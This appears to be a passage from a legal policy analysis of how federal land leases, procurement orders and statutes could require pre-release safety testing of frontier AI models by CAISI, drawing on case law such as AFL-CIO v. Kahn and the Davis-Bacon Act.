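- Companies owning or operating the data centers would sign a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, on research and evaluations to assess the models' national security and "other significant risks".
- They would also work with the government, as appropriate, on regular assessments of what models developed at the site meant for national security.

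These conditions covered more than most purchasing clauses do because they applied to models developed on the land, whether or not an agency bought them. They could therefore have covered an unreleased model in internal testing. The order also required the Defense Department to write stricter rules, with penalties, for protecting computing hardware on its sites.

The testing condition had a weakness, however, because a memorandum is usually not binding. A tenant that refused to sign one would have broken its lease, but a tenant that signed and then gave the institute no useful access might not have, unless the lease also required it to carry out the memorandum. The duty fell on whoever owned or operated the data center, so a property company that ran the building and rented the computers to a developer would have signed a memorandum about models it didn't control. The two departments could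 also leave out any of these terms they judged inconsistent with their legal authority or with national defense.

Under the order's timetable, the departments would invite proposals by the end of March 2025 and announce winners by the end of June. In April, under Trump, the Energy Department was still asking for information about sixteen possible sites, and the law firm Perkins Coie considered this request largely consistent with Biden's order. On 23 July Trump revoked Biden's order in one sentence of his own order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order still offers companies federal land but doesn't require them to let anyone test their models.

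Apparently nobody signed a lease containing Biden's conditions. Just after the revocation, the Department of Energy announced that it had selected four sites and planned to invite private partners, so it had not yet chosen tenants. There is less evidence about military land. In March 2026 the Army conditionally chose companies for data centers at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* links that effort to Trump's order and describes the deal as "not yet final".

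If a company had signed a lease before the executive order was revoked, the lease would probably have survived, because an executive order instructs agencies but doesn't rewrite their contracts. The Trump administration could still have offered to delete the testing terms, and few tenants would have refused. Biden issued the order six days before leaving office, and it would have taken at least five months to get its conditions into a lease.

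The government is still negotiating leases. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* reports that in July 2026 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency chose a contractor to negotiate for land at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, but stressed that this was not a final award. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) describes a $100 billion complex planned for Paducah, where the investment firm Brookfield was still discussing who would use the data center. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department turned down proposals for its Tennessee land in August to concentrate on completing and signing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio.

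A developer can end up outside the federal lease, as OpenAI did at Portsmouth. It signed a 20-year lease there with SB Energy, a SoftBank company, for a campus partly on Energy Department land, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*. Because OpenAI is SB Energy's tenant, a safety term in the government's lease would bind OpenAI only if SB Energy passed the term on. Even that might not be enough, because SB Energy told federal permitting officials that the data center complex would stand on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the government's site.

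These leases will outlast several presidents. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Army offered land on nine more bases for 25 years, with proposals due by 18 January 2027. A testing condition in such a lease could stay in force until the 2050s. Leaving the condition out could have equally lasting effects. Under 10 U.S.C. 2667, the government can revoke a military lease at any time unless the department's secretary decides to omit that power. Lenders with billions of dollars in a data center will want the secretary to omit it, and a later administration that wanted safety terms would then have to bargain for them.

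### How far a president can regulate through purchasing

A president can also order agencies to put a term in every contract, without waiting for each agency to negotiate it. The usual authority is the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which President Jimmy Carter relied on for his wage and price standards.

When the D.C. Circuit upheld those standards in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), it required a "sufficiently close nexus" between a president's order and the act's goals of economy and efficiency. Carter's order met that test even though excluding a low bidder might make the government pay more on some contracts. The court also warned that the act did not give the president unlimited authority.

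In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the same court struck down an order by President Bill Clinton that told agencies not to contract with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. Federal labor law lets employers hire permanent replacements, and the court held that the president could not use purchasing to take that right away. An order can therefore fail because it conflicts with another statute, even if it would save money.

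Courts have since disagreed about two of Biden's orders. Several of the rulings in the table came at a preliminary stage.

| Condition on contractors | Appeals courts that accepted it | Appeals courts that rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Wage and price standards (Carter, 1978) | D.C. Circuit | None |
| No permanent replacement of strikers (Clinton, 1995) | None | D.C. Circuit |
| Covid-19 vaccination (Biden, 2021) | Ninth Circuit, in a ruling it later vacated | Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits |
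| $15 minimum wage (Biden, 2021) | Fifth and Tenth Circuits | Ninth Circuit |

The government argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, making contractors more efficient. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument, saying it would also let a president order contractors' employees to lose weight. The court later accepted the minimum wage order because it concerned what employers paid, not their employees' medical decisions. Separate Ninth Circuit panels upheld the vaccine order and rejected the minimum wage order. The Supreme Court has not settled the question, so the outcome may depend on where a contractor sues.

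Even orders that courts accept can be short-lived. President Ronald Reagan ended Carter's program nine days after taking office, and Trump revoked the $15 minimum wage in March 2025. OMB's purchasing memos and CAISI's testing agreements also changed after the 2024 election.

### Would an order on pre-release testing survive?

Suppose a president told agencies to buy AI only from companies that gave CAISI thirty days to test every frontier model before releasing it to anyone.

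The government would argue that it buys the same models that companies sell to the public, and that a defect costs less to fix before fifty agencies have built the model into their work. One test by CAISI could also replace many separate ones. Early testing would also help protect federal networks, since attackers might use a newly released model against them whether or not any agency had bought it. Unlike the vaccine order, which concerned the health of contractors' workers, this order would concern the quality of a product, which buyers have always specified. *Kahn* also supports the government's case, because the Carter standards it upheld covered a contractor's whole business.

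A developer would answer that an agency can protect itself by testing a model before using it, as the Pentagon did with Claude, and that delaying sales to everyone else would add little protection. The delay could also cost a large developer more than its federal sales bring in, so some developers might leave the federal market and the rest might raise their prices, making government purchasing less economical. A president could use the argument about attackers to regulate any product that a criminal might use against an agency. Judges who thought the vaccine mandate too important to rest on a purchasing statute might say the same about pre-release testing, especially while Congress is considering its own AI bills.

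The developer has the better argument against this version of the order. The order would be most likely to survive in the D.C. Circuit, where *Kahn* is still precedent, and would probably fail in the three circuits that rejected the vaccine mandate. A narrower order requiring CAISI to test a model before any agency uses it would be much more closely connected to purchasing and would probably survive almost anywhere.

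An order between these two could require developers to give CAISI a model on the day they release it to private customers, and make agencies wait thirty days before using it. This would not delay private sales, but the public would be using the model while CAISI tested it.

### Outsiders and secret terms

If an agency stops enforcing a safety clause, the people the clause protects usually can't enforce it themselves. *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011) concerned agreements between drug companies and the federal health department that capped prices for clinics and hospitals serving poor patients. Santa Clara County, which ran some of these facilities, sued to enforce the agreements, claiming that the companies had overcharged its facilities. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit. The price caps came from a statute that gave the facilities no right to sue, and the agreements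 only repeated what the statute required, so allowing the suit would have bypassed Congress's choice.

That reasoning wouldn't apply directly to an AI clause that an agency negotiated without a statute behind it. But the Court also relied on the ordinary rule that an outsider can enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give it that right. Courts are reluctant to find that intent in government contracts, because almost all of them are supposed to benefit the public.

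The parties could state the intention in a clause such as "Any operator of a computer system that a Covered Model enters without permission may enforce this duty against the Developer." With suitable wording on scope, this clause could have given Hugging Face a contract claim after the break-in of July 2026. Developers would strongly resist such a clause because they could not predict how many people might sue. Without one, an injured company has to rely on other law, such as negligence, though it might use the broken promise as evidence.

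Secrecy further weakens outside pressure. Tillipman notes that OpenAI called its Pentagon arrangement an "agreement", a "contract" and a "deal" without identifying the legal instrument, which determines who hears disputes. She adds in Washington Technology that the company has not disclosed the notice, cure and dispute terms that would limit its right to terminate. Outsiders therefore could not tell if those terms changed.

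Freedom of Information Act requests have been less likely to uncover changes to contract terms since the Supreme Court made it easier to withhold business information in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A company no longer has to prove that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. It can be enough that the company normally keeps the information private and the government promised to do the same. Public spending databases list contractors and dollar amounts but generally not the clauses, so a modification that removed an audit requirement might appear there as an administrative change worth zero dollars.

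Agencies could publish the safety terms and every waiver of them, while keeping prices, test questions and military details confidential. Newspapers, members of Congress and losing bidders could then object when an official dropped a duty.

### Comparison with a statute

A federal statute on frontier AI would differ from a contract on each of these points.

| | Contract | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that sign, and their suppliers if the terms flow down | Every developer Congress chooses to cover, including those with no government sales |
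| Who can enforce | The agency, and whistleblowers in cases of fraud | Federal agencies, states or private people, as Congress decides |
| Who can repeal | The parties together, or the government alone by terminating | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto |
| What is public | Whatever the parties publish or a records request obtains | The full text and the votes, though companies' reports may stay confidential |

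Supporters of contracts can reply that statutes can fail too, because Congress can repeal them and a president can refuse to enforce them. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. After the deadline passed in January 2025, President Trump repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law while he arranged a sale. A president who disliked an AI testing law could also order the department not to enforce it.

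The TikTok law still had some effect. Apple and Google kept the app out of their American stores for several weeks after Trump's first order, because the law remained in force and a later administration might have sued them. A new president can enforce a statute that the previous one ignored, but once the parties delete a safety clause from a contract, the new president has to negotiate again with a developer that may have more bargaining power.

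Congress can combine the two methods by requiring agencies to use a particular clause. Under the Davis-Bacon Act of 1931, federal construction contracts worth more than $2,000 must include a term requiring contractors to pay at least the wages prevailing in the area. The requirement has lasted 95 years, including under administrations that disliked it. The act lets the president suspend it in a national emergency, and in September 2005 President George W. Bush did so in areas hit by Hurricane Katrina. Because he had to suspend it openly, members of his own party could object, and he restored it two months later after they did.

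A similar law for AI could require every contract for a frontier model to include a clause requiring the supplier to test the model, report incidents and give CAISI access. It could also forbid contracting officers to remove the clause and make agencies publish any waiver. Congress has not yet gone this far. For example, it told the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it buys but left the contract terms to officials. If a law prescribed the clause, a court would have stronger grounds to read it into a contract that omitted it, as the court did in *Christian*. The law would also strengthen a fraud case, because a supplier would struggle to argue that a term was immaterial if Congress had required it in every contract.
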